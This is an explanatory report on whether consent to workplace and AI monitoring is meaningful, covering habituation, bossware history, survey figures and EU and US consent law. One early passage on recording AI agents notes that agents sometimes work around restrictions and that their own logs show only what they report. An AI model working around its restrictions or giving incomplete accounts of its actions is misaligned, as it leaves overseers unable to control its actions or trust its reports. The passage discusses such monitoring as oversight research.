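# Habituation to monitoring and meaningful consent to AI oversight tools

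## What it means to consent to being monitored

Consent to monitoring is a person's agreement to let someone else observe, record or analyse their activity. Employers ask for it when they install tracking software on work computers, and app makers ask for it in their terms of service. AI companies increasingly need it because their products take in whatever is on a user's screen or within range of a microphone. When someone objects to such a tool, its owner often replies that the people being monitored agreed to it. Whether that is a good reply depends on how they came to agree. People who have grown used to cameras and trackers may agree more readily than they once would have, without having learned anything new about the risk.

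### Two kinds of tool

The term "AI oversight tool" covers both software that uses AI to watch people and software that records AI agents at work, along with the people around them.

Bossware, the familiar example of monitoring software, records employees' keystrokes, websites, screenshots and idle time for their employer. Researchers use a broader term, electronic performance monitoring, for any use of technology to observe, record and analyse how employees work. This includes much older equipment. *Workplace Surveillance* (Rosenblat, Kneese and boyd, 2014) describes call-centre systems that time and record calls and track what staff do between them. With AI, employers may also obtain inferred information that workers never wrote down. *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues, 2023) mentions models that estimate a worker's stress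 from keyboard, webcam, calendar and email activity.

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task on its own by running commands, opening files and calling other software. Owners have good reason to record their agents, since agents make mistakes and sometimes work around restrictions. Agents usually log their own reasoning steps, actions and tool outputs. According to *AgentSpy* (2026), that log holds only what the agent reports and does not show what happens inside scripts the agent runs. The paper's system therefore records network traffic and system calls (a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file) for the agent and every process it starts. According to OpenAI researchers in *How we monitor internal coding agents*, the company reviews nearly all the traffic of its internal coding agents with the full conversation in view. The UK's data protection regulator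 has suggested that organisations may need a standalone system to watch their agents' logs, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026).

A faithful record of an agent that sorts someone's inbox will contain some of that person's mail, including messages from people who have never heard of the agent, even though these recorders aren't built to spy on office workers. The problem is greater with always-on assistants, which listen, watch or record continuously so that they can help when needed, because they also pick up bystanders. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) points out that the user cannot consent on a bystander's behalf. It also recommends that a personal agent log which components accessed personal information and with whose authorisation, which is sensible but creates another record.

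### What makes consent meaningful

Clicking "agree" does not necessarily carry moral weight. Levinson and Pozen's *Disconsents* (2026) uses "assent" for bare acquiescence, which may or may not amount to valid consent. It finds general agreement among philosophers and lawyers about what lowers the weight of consent. If a worker accepts her employer's screen recorder, for example, her acceptance counts for less the more the employer threatened her, the more power the employer holds over her, and the less chance she had to change or refuse the terms. It also counts for less if she had poor information or could not understand and act on it. These factors vary by degree, but the law mostly treats consent as either present or absent, so an agreement can be legally valid and still deserve little respect.

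Consent is meaningful when someone understands what she is agreeing to, could refuse without serious consequences, and can withdraw. She must also be agreeing to a specific purpose, because nobody can understand an open-ended request.

Chowdhary and colleagues studied how these conditions fail in practice. They ran six focus groups with 15 participants, including managers, software developers and people with experience of union organising, and showed them an imaginary wellbeing app called Amellio, which collects data from a work device and a wearable sensor. Using Amellio is optional, though managers encourage it. Fifteen people reacting to an imaginary product cannot show how common a problem is, but the participants found many places where a consent form goes wrong.

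One participant noticed that even the researchers' improved form asked people to tick boxes before it described how the company would analyse the data. The form made Amellio optional, but participants expected workers to agree for fear of disappointing a manager or losing a job. One thought that meeting the manager to discuss doubts would amount to "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Refusing can also cost money. Rosenblat and colleagues describe a health screening at the pharmacy company CVS that employees could decline only if they paid $600 a year more for the company's health plan.

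Purpose was a problem because the original Amellio form required workers to share every kind of data or none. The more familiar worry about purpose is function creep, the use of data for purposes beyond the one first given. For example, a worker who accepts screenshots as a security measure has not agreed to their later use in scoring performance.

The option to withdraw is the condition of consent that designers seem to forget most easily. One participant compared consent to a front door that people pass through once, with no clear way back to review the terms. Partial withdrawal is sometimes possible. When Meta tracked its employees' computer activity in 2026, workers could request half-hour pauses and ask for a permanent exclusion, though it was not guaranteed, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We have heard your concerns'*. Meta suspended the programme after protests and an internal data leak,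 according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

The focus groups also discussed a fifth condition, enthusiasm, which the researchers took from a model of sexual consent. Some participants saw no need for it, because they accept many services as a trade-off, without enthusiasm, and do not feel wronged. That seems right for office software, so the definition above leaves enthusiasm out.

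Even a carefully written consent form can fail to secure meaningful consent if it is presented at the wrong time. Richards and Hartzog (2019) argue in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* that digital consent is most valid when people face the choice rarely, can easily picture the harm, and have reason to take the decision seriously. Requests to accept monitoring tend to fall short of the first two conditions, because they arrive among dozens of other prompts and the harm from a screen recorder is hard to picture on the day it is installed.

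Two other things often pass for consent. One is notice, which means telling people that they are monitored, whether or not they may refuse. *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy*, the first chapter of the book *The Privacy Fallacy*, explains the limits of notice with a sign on a fence. The sign can inform walkers that they are trespassing, but a sign threatening to shoot them does not give the homeowner a right to shoot. In the same way, a banner on a login screen tells staff about the recorder and adds nothing to whatever right the employer already had to run it. (An honest notice may still be better than a request for agreement that nobody can turn down.)

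Compliance can also be mistaken for consent. Rosenblat and colleagues describe call-centre workers who, under constant measurement, talked to answering machines and recorded the calls as sales. A manager would be wrong to assume consent because such workers log in each morning and file no complaint.

### Habituation, norm drift and resignation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something as it is repeated, without any new information about whether it is harmful. For example, a customer notices the security camera above a shop entrance on her first visit but no longer notices it by her thirtieth, although she knows no more than before about who keeps the footage. *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024) describes people who take surveillance systems for granted in this way, as too commonplace to be worth critical thought.

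Norm drift is a gradual change in what a group regards as acceptable monitoring. Hartzog and colleagues recall that people once resisted cameras as a tool for snoops. Now nearly everyone carries one in a pocket, and nobody at a party remarks on it. A norm can drift even if no individual habituates, because people leave a group and others join. For example, someone hired into an office that already uses bossware has never experienced that office without it.

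Digital resignation looks like habituation from the outside, but the person's wishes have not changed. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, define it as wanting to control the information companies hold about you but feeling unable to. A standard example is a user who dislikes Facebook's tracking but stays because all her friends are there. Draper and Turow consider resignation a rational response that routine corporate practices encourage.

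Drift in what seems normal can weaken consent by changing the attitudes of the person who agrees. Drawing on experiments by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, Hartzog and colleagues suggest that as a practice becomes more frequent, people come to see it as more normal as well as more widespread, and what seems normal tends to feel better, even to someone who still thinks it wrong. A worker then loses the discomfort that might have made her stop and read the request. Every condition of meaningful consent could still hold on paper. She has the information, could refuse and could withdraw next week, but she agrees because it no longer occurs to her to question the request. How often this happens is uncertain. Hartzog and colleagues concede that they don't know whether routine surveillance makes people favour surveillance, and that the studies best suited to settle this would have to follow people over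 years.

Drift can also change the standard by which others judge whether the agreement is reasonable, even if the worker herself doesn't change. Suppose she comes from a company without screen recorders and finds the idea repellent, but her new colleagues have had one for years. She now looks fussy to them and to the manager or judge who hears her complaint, and refusing does her more harm than it would have done the first person asked. Hartzog and colleagues think this process reinforces itself. Small intrusions, which they call "privacy nicks", each cause too little harm for the law to address, but people get used to them. A larger intrusion then meets less resistance and becomes the new baseline, to which further small intrusions are added.

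Courts can add to the effect, since parts of privacy law depend on what people currently expect. Some judges prefer to wait for norms around a new technology to settle before ruling. *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law*, an article about US constitutional limits on searches, objects that by waiting, courts give up power over how those norms form.

### What 380 clicks leave unknown

Suppose an employer asks its 400 staff to accept a screen recorder on their work computers. Within a week, 380 click "agree", and management reports that 95% of staff consented.

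The figure is accurate as a count of clicks. It leaves all of the following unknown:

- how many of the 380 read the request, and how many of those understood what the recorder captures (a bank balance in another window, say, or a message from a colleague who is ill);
- what they thought would happen if they refused;
- whether the 20 others refused, were on leave, or never opened the email, and what happened to them afterwards;
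- which purpose people had in mind when they clicked, and whether the employer will keep to it;
- whether anyone could change their mind in March, and would know how;
- how many had worked under a recorder before, and whether they would have clicked "agree" before that experience;
- whether they are content, indifferent or resigned;
- what the clients and colleagues whose words appear on those screens would have answered, since nobody asked them.

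Some of these gaps are easy to fill. The employer could find out within a day why 20 people did not click. Prior exposure is much harder to account for, because a count taken in a single week does not show what the same people would have accepted five years earlier.

### Three positions

People who disagree about the worth of the 380 clicks usually hold one of three views about drift.

Hartzog and colleagues argue that drift erodes consent. On this view, some of the 380 agreed only because earlier monitoring had worn down their resistance, so their click is weaker evidence of what they want than the same click from someone new to surveillance.

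On a more relaxed view, drift is ordinary adjustment to new technology. People also got used to text messages and satellite navigation, and hardly anyone thinks their judgement suffered. *Normalizing Surveillance* (Selinger and Rhee, 2021) sides with the worriers but states the challenge fairly by asking why this change should be alarming when definitions of privacy and the norms that protect it change anyway. If adjustment is all that happened, the 380 have found out that they can live with recorders, and their agreement is as good as any other.

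Others hold that consent to monitoring was rarely meaningful to begin with. Levinson and Pozen trace the idea back through the legal scholars Robert Hale and Morris Cohen, who argued in the early twentieth century that workers accept the terms of employment under economic pressure that the law helps create. Newer versions of the argument concern data. Bietti (2019), in *Consent as a Free Pass*, denies that consent to online platforms can provide the moral justification regulators expect of it, and Lemley, in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, reports that privacy scholars are abandoning the notice-and-consent model "in droves". If they are right, habituation hardly matters to the employer's figure, because 380 clicks from people who had never seen a screen recorder would have been about equally weak evidence of meaningful consent.

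## How employee monitoring software spread, and what workers said about it

To show that workers have grown used to monitoring, we need to know what employers collected in earlier and later periods, from how many people, and what those people thought of it. The historical record goes back more than a century and is fairly good on what employers collected, but much weaker on how many of them did so.

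### From the stopwatch to the call counter

Rosenblat and colleagues trace monitoring in US workplaces to Frederick Winslow Taylor, a mechanical engineer who advised businesses on efficiency around 1900. Taylor broke jobs into small steps and measured how workers carried them out, so that managers could set the method and the pace. Some managers turned the timing into a contest to get workers to go along with it. Offices followed with the Modern Efficiency Desk of 1915, a flat metal desk set in long rows. It lacked the cubbyholes and folding wings that had kept clerks' papers out of sight. All of this was done openly, and workers who were timed could see someone standing beside them with a stopwatch.

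Telephone systems and computers made that person unnecessary. A call-centre system could feed an agent a new call every three or four minutes and log each sign-in, while a supervisor listened from another room. In *The Electronic Supervisor*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1987), which advised the US Congress, examined how employers were using computers to measure the speed and accuracy of office work. Some of its worries sound current. An employer could use call accounting, the automatic logging of calls from each telephone, to build a profile of an employee's personal and professional contacts and harass her with it. A broader fear was that employers would use the new tools for control for its own sake, beyond what they needed to organise the work.

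About 6 million office workers had their work partly evaluated by computer at the time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Growing concern about privacy on the job*. The article also reports that one proposal in Congress would have required employers' equipment to play an audible tone while they listened to staff phone calls, but that no bill dealt with computers. In the early 1990s, a U.S. Senate committee heard evidence on S. 516, a bill that would have required employers to notify staff of electronic monitoring. The bill never became law, although its sponsor stressed that it prohibited nothing. According to the UC Berkeley Labor Center's *35 Years Under Electronic Monitoring and Still Waiting for Worker Rights*, the Office of Technology Assessment had advised Congress to "wait and see" because there was too little data to justify regulation.

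Estimates of how many people employers monitored then rose sharply, partly because they used a broader definition of monitoring. The Moscow Times' *Computers Snoop on Workers*, from the 1990s, gives a figure of 20 million Americans, or one worker in six, extrapolated from a survey of 301 companies. *Electronic monitoring in the workplace* cites analysts who put the number at 26 million by 1993. The 1987 figure of 6 million counted office workers whom employers evaluated with computer statistics, while the later figures counted anyone whose work left an electronic trace that the employer tracked. Of the 26 million, only 10 million had their work evaluated and their pay set from computer statistics. Comparing that group with the original 6 million suggests growth of about two-thirds in six years, rather than a quadrupling.

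### Email, web and keystroke logs

By the 1990s employers could also read what their staff wrote. The report behind the Moscow Times article identified access to email as a fast-growing concern. Monitored workers reported boredom, tension and anger, and many companies admitted that they learned little of use.

The best-known figures for the next decade date from 2007, when the American Management Association and the ePolicy Institute surveyed 294 US companies. According to a summary by Rosenblat and colleagues, two-thirds of the employers monitored internet use, and nearly half tracked content, keystrokes and time at the keyboard. More than a third of companies with at least 1,000 employees paid people to read outgoing mail. Employers mostly cited time lost to the web, leaks of trade secrets and legal liability for what employees did online.

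So keystroke logging was common among the companies in that survey 13 years before the pandemic, and 2020 is too late a starting date for drift. But the survey doesn't show how many workers were logged, because it counted a company that logged 50 call-centre agents out of a staff of 5,000 the same as one that logged everybody.

Few measures from this period allow a comparison over time, but one exists for union elections, in which US workers vote on whether to have a union. According to surveys of union organisers cited in *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024), employers used electronic surveillance in 14% of elections between 1999 and 2003 and in 32% between 2016 and 2021. Organisers are not neutral observers, but that was as true in the first period as in the second, so the rise is probably real.

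It is much harder to find out what employers told their staff about these logs than what they logged. The logging of web visits was not visible on the screen, so employees who weren't told about it had little chance of discovering it.

### Monitoring people at home

When offices closed in 2020, many managers could no longer see their staff and looked for software to monitor them. Privacy International's *WFH*, published in June 2022, reports that global demand for employee monitoring software was 108% above its pre-pandemic level in April 2020 and 70% above it in May. Searches for how to monitor employees working from home were up 1,705% on the year before in April and 652% in May. Many statements that monitoring "doubled" in the pandemic are based on these figures. They measure interest, which was already falling by May, rather than how many employers installed a product or kept it.

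Some of the products recorded every keystroke and mouse movement, and others switched on the webcam at intervals to check that the employee was at her desk and paying attention. Coworker, a US non-profit that helps workers organise, built a database of 550 companies in this industry, 182 of which offered performance monitoring.

Employers did not necessarily have to buy separate monitoring software, because ordinary office software had begun to include some of the same functions. In 2020 Microsoft released Productivity Score, which rated organisations on how their staff used Microsoft's programs and at first let administrators look up figures for named employees. Researchers and privacy campaigners objected, and Microsoft removed the names that December.

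Other parts of Microsoft 365 still showed figures for individuals. Privacy International, drawing partly on research by a computer science graduate at University College London, looked at what an administrator of the software could see in 2022. The usage and productivity reports gave totals for the organisation, though in a small firm a manager might easily work out who was behind them. In the administrator's page for Teams, the chat and meeting program, an administrator could select a person and see how long she had spent on calls, how many messages she had exchanged and how many group and one-to-one meetings she had attended. Employees produced this data by default as they did their jobs, and an employer could consult it without their knowledge. This matters for consent because employees may never be asked for it, and opening a word processor gives them no reason to consider the objections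 they might have to installing a tracker.

### What home workers would accept in 2020

The most careful study of opinion from this period is by Vitak and Zimmer, in *Surveillance and the future of work*. They surveyed 645 US adults who had kept the same employer throughout 2020 and had worked from home for at least part of it. The paper dates the fieldwork to autumn 2020. (A later summary by others gives 2022, which would put the answers in a very different stage of the pandemic.)

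Vitak and Zimmer started from the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that people judge a flow of information by whether it fits the norms of its setting. Asking whether someone "minds monitoring" is then too crude. Instead, each respondent read 35 short scenarios in which the company was about to start collecting data through new software. Four things varied at random:

- the data, with 14 options such as work emails, keystrokes, body temperature or images of the home workspace;
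- the purpose, with 13 options such as productivity, information security or promotion decisions;
- the recipient, with six options, from the direct supervisor to an anonymous dashboard for coworkers;
- the limits on collection, with four options, such as business hours only.

That makes 4,368 possible scenarios. In one, the company might record all keys typed during business hours, for the HR department, to improve productivity. Respondents rated how appropriate each scenario was and how much it would concern them, on a scale from 1 to 7.

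The averages were 4.17 for appropriateness and 4.87 for concern, so people on the whole found the monitoring slightly more appropriate than not but still worried about it. An employee may think her employer is entitled to her data and still fear what it will do with them. A survey with only one of these questions could have reported either that workers accept monitoring or that they are anxious about it, depending on which question it included.

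The kind of data made by far the largest difference. Vitak and Zimmer used the content of work emails as the yardstick, since few people expect those to be private. Respondents judged the following less appropriate, and more worrying, than having their emails read:

- work chat messages;
- data about physical or mental health;
- social media posts;
- data from a mobile phone;
- time spent on websites unrelated to work;
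- video or images of the home workspace.

Only the number and length of work sessions did better than email. The result for the home workspace is striking because these people were on video calls all the time. They evidently considered letting the employer collect pictures of the kitchen different from letting colleagues see it in a meeting.

The purpose respondents objected to most was lowering health costs for "healthy" employees. They also disliked using the data for promotion decisions, monthly targets and reducing distractions, and they did not want teammates or coworkers to see it. Of the four limits, they least liked the one that let collection continue after they returned to the workplace.

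Vitak and Zimmer found no difference between women and men when they averaged over all the scenarios, but they did find differences on particular items. Women were more concerned than men about some kinds of data and some purposes, especially those related to health. Vitak and Zimmer connect this with pregnancy discrimination and with the heavier load of care that women carried in the lockdowns. Men were more uneasy than women about data going to their direct supervisor or to HR. The evidence is strongest for type of data, where the link with gender was clearly significant for both concern and appropriateness. The test for gender and purpose found no overall link, and the test for gender and recipient was only just significant for concern and not significant for appropriateness.

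The sample was mostly white and university-educated, and it left out warehouse, retail and gig workers, whom employers often watch more closely. Vitak and Zimmer suspect that people tolerated monitoring more than usual during the emergency. If so, the survey is a poor baseline for measuring drift in acceptance, since a later survey could find less acceptance just because the emergency had ended.

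### What workers did about it

Surveys about hypothetical monitoring don't show what happens once employers install the software. In *It's Always a Losing Game*, Sum, Shi and Fox (2024) studied this using posts from nine work-related Reddit forums and ten interviews. They started with 9,362 posts from 2019 to 2022, kept 783 about workplace surveillance, and analysed 200 of those. The interviewees came from six countries and had jobs ranging from customer support to bar work, and three had been managers.

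Many workers had learned about the monitoring in pieces. An engineer in India, who trained chatbots on the side, heard from his manager that a program called Hubstaff would log the websites he visited and take a screenshot every ten minutes. He found out from YouTube videos that it could also record mouse movements, keyboard activity and idle time. Coworkers who had already been disciplined told him he had to keep a productivity score of 85%, but he never learned how the score was calculated. One operations manager kept the monitoring from her staff because she thought knowing about it would make them anxious, though judging by the other interviews, not being told also made workers anxious.

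People objected more to how far monitoring reached than to monitoring itself. Some thought that recording calls was reasonable for training or accountability. A customer support worker in the US described tracking call times, waiting times and customer satisfaction scores as "normal". One of her later employers required new staff to be on camera for eight hours a day during training, and she left another when it could look into her computer without warning. She had kept her idea of what was normal through several years of worse practice, which is slight evidence against the view that exposure always makes people accept monitoring.

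A marketing coordinator in Mexico had her employer's tracker on her own computer, because she could not afford a second one, and she could not switch it off. Her colleagues told her that this was what they had signed up for. When she described her situation on Reddit, strangers told her to quit, and she came to think that she had been "downplaying" how the company treated its staff. Hearing from remote workers whose employers did not track them changed her mind. Her colleagues, who had the same software but only each other to compare experiences with, saw much less wrong with it.

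Open refusal was rare and risky, and almost none of what workers did or said instead would have shown up on an employer's dashboard. The customer support worker had seen colleagues lose their jobs for keeping their cameras off, so on bad days she said hers was broken. Others used mouse jigglers, devices or scripts that move the pointer so that the software registers activity, and one Reddit user got the same effect by jamming a hairpin into a keyboard. Some stretched out their tasks or kept their banking and social media on a separate phone. On Reddit, the most frequent advice was to quit.

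These people may not be typical. Sum and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users are disproportionately young, white, male and American, and that the word "surveillance" in their advertisement probably attracted critics. Of the 200 posts, 78 came from two forums with an explicit political leaning, r/antiwork and r/WorkersStrikeBack. The study is good evidence that these kinds of objection and evasion exist, but not of how common they are.

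### Scores from AI

Older software counted things, and a manager judged the results. Newer products also make at least a first judgement. One system inferred the customer support worker's mood from her voice, and it once flagged her three times in a single call for anger she says she did not feel. Each flag led a supervisor to review the call, so a wrong inference brought more monitoring. Another interviewee had taught English online under software that assessed her face and gestures. It notified her that she had smiled in only 17 of 30 minutes, and repeated flags could reduce her pay.

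By 2026 such tools had reached fast-food restaurants. Burger King announced a chatbot called Patty that runs in employees' headsets and tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you", according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Patty also alerts employees when a soda fountain is running low. A worker can't easily accept the soda alerts and decline the monitoring of her speech, since both come through the same headset.

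ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026) gives accounts from other jobs. A pharmacist said her employer timed her phone calls and appointments and asked in evaluations why she took so long with each patient, even though she often worked through interpreters. A writing teacher discovered that an administrator was reading her students' papers. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker said many employers are open about their tools and involve employee boards in reviewing them, while others rank and score workers without telling them.

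Telling workers about a tool may not be enough. The same article describes an investigation by researchers at three US universities, who found that some of the most common monitoring programs passed workers' names, email addresses and other personal data to hundreds of outside companies, including data brokers, without clearly disclosing it. Even the employer may not have known about this function creep. The marketing coordinator in Mexico had wondered about this kind of sharing when she noticed the advertisements she was getting.

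### How many people employers monitor now

Estimates of how common employee monitoring was in roughly the same years range from about a tenth of workers to nine-tenths of firms. Most of the gap comes from differences in who answered the surveys and what counted as monitoring.

Consultancies supplied many of the figures that journalists quoted after 2020, and Hertel-Fernandez lists several. Gartner found that the share of large businesses using monitoring tools had doubled since the start of the pandemic, to about 60%. In 2022 International Data Corporation put the share at nearly 70% among North American employers with at least 500 staff, while PricewaterhouseCoopers found that 37% of human resources leaders had introduced productivity monitoring for remote workers. Hertel-Fernandez groups such figures with "private-sector research without transparent methods", so outsiders cannot check whether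 they are right.

For his own survey, the polling company YouGov asked 1,273 US workers in July 2024 what their organisations monitored, and 68.5% reported at least one form of electronic monitoring some or all of the time. That total includes cameras, which 44.6% reported and which may be there for shoplifters. A smaller share, 36.8%, reported productivity monitoring, which is closer to what people mean by bossware. Black workers were more likely than white workers to report some form of monitoring (82% against 65%), largely because of the jobs and industries they work in.

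*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on the largest recent survey, conducted by telephone with 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Employers digitally recorded the working hours of 37% of workers and used swipe cards or similar to log the movements of 36%. The shares were much lower for internet use (14%), calls or emails (12%), and keystrokes, screens or documents (11%). A summary of the survey, the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), calls the first two forms of monitoring "lighter". The distinction matters because a combined total would hide how much less common screen capture is than door badges.

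Other official figures cover algorithmic management, the use of software to direct, monitor or evaluate workers, which need not involve AI. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that 17% of European workers said in 2024 that a computer program monitored their performance to a large or some extent. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, cites two EU surveys that put the share of workers affected by any kind of algorithmic management at 42.3% and 51.3%, and criticises the inconsistent measurement. Managers reported the highest figures. In the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of US managers said that their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. A firm that uses only a shift scheduler counts, and a note to the brief attributes the high totals to this broad definition.

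Some groups report monitoring at rates far above any national average. In a survey of people who do professional work remotely through online platforms in Europe, half reported screen surveillance and three-quarters reported constant time tracking (WageIndicator, *Algorithmic control shapes platform work*, 2026).

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | US managers | Any software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers | 90% |
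| Hertel-Fernandez | US workers, 2024 | Any electronic monitoring, including cameras | 68.5% |
| WageIndicator | Online platform workers in Europe | Screen surveillance | About 50% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | EU workers, 2024–25 | Digital recording of working hours | 37% |
| Hertel-Fernandez | US workers, 2024 | Productivity monitoring | 36.8% |
| Eurofound | European workers, 2024 | A program that monitors performance | 17% |
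| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | EU workers, 2024–25 | Keystrokes, screen or document use | 11% |

The 11% is probably the most useful number in the table for judging bossware, at least for Europe. It is likely somewhat low, since workers can only report monitoring they know about.

The same problem affects the figures on notice. Roughly half of the monitored workers in the EU survey said their employer had explicitly informed them of the monitoring. But workers monitored in secret would mostly have answered that there was no monitoring, so the survey would not have counted them as monitored. The true share who received notice must therefore be lower than half. Union contracts in the US do not make up for this lack of notice. Of 985 union members who remembered their last contract negotiation, 20.6% recalled a clause requiring notification about monitoring or automated management, and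 14.6% recalled a limit on what the employer could collect, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026).

### Did employers switch the emergency tools off?

Vitak and Zimmer's respondents least wanted monitoring that continued after the emergency. It is surprisingly hard to establish whether the monitoring did continue.

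There is some evidence that many of the monitoring tools that spread during the pandemic stayed in use. ABC News reported in August 2026 that employers were still using a vast array of them. The California Labor Lab, a research centre, writes that such surveillance has only become more widespread since 2020, though it relies on other studies for this claim. Vitak and Zimmer write that monitoring also outlasted an earlier emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they write, US employers expanded electronic monitoring and background checks, workers were willing to give up some privacy for protection, and the monitoring kept growing after the threat receded.

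There is little evidence that companies withdrew monitoring introduced during the pandemic. Microsoft removed employees' names from Productivity Score within weeks of the objections, but left individual figures on the Teams administrator's page. Meta reversed course by suspending its tracking programme in 2026, but that programme was unrelated to the pandemic.

No study has followed the same employers from 2020 onwards and recorded which monitoring they switched on and off. Vitak and Zimmer called for follow-up research on whether the policies of the early months were still in force three years later. The EU survey can't show this, because its only predecessor covered just Germany and Spain in 2022 and 2023, after the emergency purchases. The EU survey's figure of 11% for keystroke, screen and document monitoring looks low compared with the headlines of 2020. Perhaps many employers tried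 such software and gave it up, or perhaps most of those who searched for it in April 2020 never bought it. Which explanation is right matters for drift, because workers can only have grown used to monitoring they experienced.

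## What the law asks of consent, and where it relies on expectations

We cannot tell from 380 clicks whether any of the staff could have said no. That question is central to European law but mostly absent from American law. A separate problem arises in cases that depend on how much privacy people could reasonably expect, because monitoring that is already common can make further monitoring easier to defend.

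### The European test: could she have refused?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Article 7 puts the burden of proving consent on the organisation that relies on it. The EU's national regulators agree on common guidance through the European Data Protection Board. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) interpret the GDPR's definition to mean that consent is invalid if the person had no real choice, felt compelled to agree, or would have suffered for refusing.

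Employees' consent rarely meets this standard. The Board thinks an employee is unlikely to be able to respond freely to her employer's request to switch on workplace cameras, because she depends on the employer and may fear the consequences of refusing. That fear can be enough to keep her consent from being free, even if the employer has never punished anyone. The Board concludes that consent cannot be the legal basis for most handling of staff data.

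It allows exceptions where employees face no adverse consequences at all, whether or not they consent. Its example is a film crew shooting in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background, and anyone who doesn't gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends.

The Board's guidelines are detailed enough to yield a set of questions for any particular request:

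- **What does refusing cost?** Substantial extra charges, intimidation or a worse service all count against the organisation. The $600 a year that CVS employees paid for declining a health screening would be hard to defend in the EU.
- **Does the same organisation offer an equivalent without the extra data use?** If it does, people have a choice. A rival's offer does not count.
- **Can she accept one purpose and refuse another?** Screenshots for security and screenshots for scoring performance need separate answers.
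- **Can she change her mind at no cost?** The Board describes a lifestyle app that asks for access to the phone's motion sensor, which it does not need, and then works less well once a user withdraws. It concludes that her consent was never valid and that the company must delete the movement data.

The last of these is stricter than it looks, since the way an employer treats someone who withdraws consent in March can show that her agreement in January was invalid. Even if consent passes every test, the employer still may not collect data that the stated purpose doesn't require.

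### What employers rely on instead

Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data under the GDPR. *Conditions for Valid Consent*, from Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC), lists the other five: carrying out a contract, meeting a legal duty, protecting someone's vital interests, doing a public task, and pursuing what the law calls legitimate interests.

Some of these legal bases fit ordinary personnel work well. Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Opinion on Data Processing at Work*, a law firm's summary of earlier EU guidance, gives the examples of data an employer has to handle to pay its staff and calculate their tax. The same bases fit bossware badly. To rely on the contract, an employer must show a direct and objective link between the data and carrying out the contract, which is difficult to show for screenshots if people did the same job for years without them.

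Most monitoring therefore has to rest on legitimate interests. The employer names a legitimate purpose, such as preventing leaks, shows that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate, and weighs its interest against those of the staff. An employee can object to the monitoring but cannot veto it. So an EU employer can sometimes monitor staff lawfully without consent, and getting their consent usually does not make unlawful monitoring lawful.

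### The American test: did she know?

The main federal statute in the United States is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. It prohibits intercepting phone calls, emails and other communications, with an exception when one party has given prior consent. The exception does not require that people be able to refuse without negative consequences.

Courts also accept implied consent, which they infer when someone knows about monitoring and carries on regardless, but they limit it to the monitoring the person knew about. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Co.* (1983), a saleswoman worked under a policy that let supervisors listen to sales calls, and a supervisor listened to her talk with a friend about her interview with another company. A federal appeals court held that her consent to the monitoring of sales calls did not extend to personal calls. In *Deal v. Spears* (1992), shop owners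 had told an employee only that they might monitor calls to cut down on personal use. Another appeals court found that she had not consented to the recordings they then made.

These rulings protect workers from monitoring they don't expect, but do little for a worker who knows exactly what the software does, hates it and needs the job.

Under the Act, employers need no consent for some monitoring. A company can generally read messages stored on its own email system, and a screenshot of a spreadsheet may not capture any communication. Screenshots of emails are less clear, since the need for consent can depend on whether the software copied the message in transit.

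A few states also require employers to notify employees of monitoring. New York's law, in force since May 2022, requires private employers that monitor phone, email or internet use to tell new employees in writing, obtain an acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. Fines start at $500 and rise to $3,000 for a third violation. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws.

An employer can meet New York's notice requirement by announcing that any or all such use may be monitored at any time and by any lawful means, without naming the product or describing what it records. The employee's signature confirms that she received the notice, and the law gives her no right to refuse.

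### The 400 employees in Dublin and in New York

Suppose the 400 employees work in Dublin. A regulator should start with the 20 who did not click. If the recorder runs on their computers anyway, clicking made no difference, so nobody had a real choice. If it runs only on the other 380 employees' computers, the regulator would want to know whether the 20 kept the same duties, pay and prospects, as in the film-crew example. The employer would also need to get consent separately for each purpose and let any of the 380 switch the recorder off later.

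Even then, the agreement would cover only the staff. The clients whose messages appear on those screens have not agreed, so the employer needs another legal basis for their data. It would have done better to rely on legitimate interests from the start, because EU regulators do not let an organisation switch to a different basis retrospectively once the consent it relied on proves invalid.

The 20 hardly matter in New York, where employers have to collect the acknowledgement at hiring, so this employer may have had most of the signatures on file before it bought the recorder. Under the federal Act, anyone who read the email and kept working has arguably given implied consent, even if they deliberately didn't click the button. The same week of clicks could therefore count as close to 400 consents in New York and none in Dublin.

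### "They can always leave"

One defence of the American approach is that a worker who dislikes the recorder can look for an employer without one, and if she stays, she has presumably judged the job worth it. Economists add that employers must pay more to fill jobs with unpleasant features, a premium they call a compensating wage differential. If that holds for monitoring, recorded workers are already paid extra for accepting it. Forbidding the bargain could also hurt some of them. Someone who would rather be recorded at home than commute two hours a day loses out if her employer can no longer use the recorder and calls everyone back to the office.

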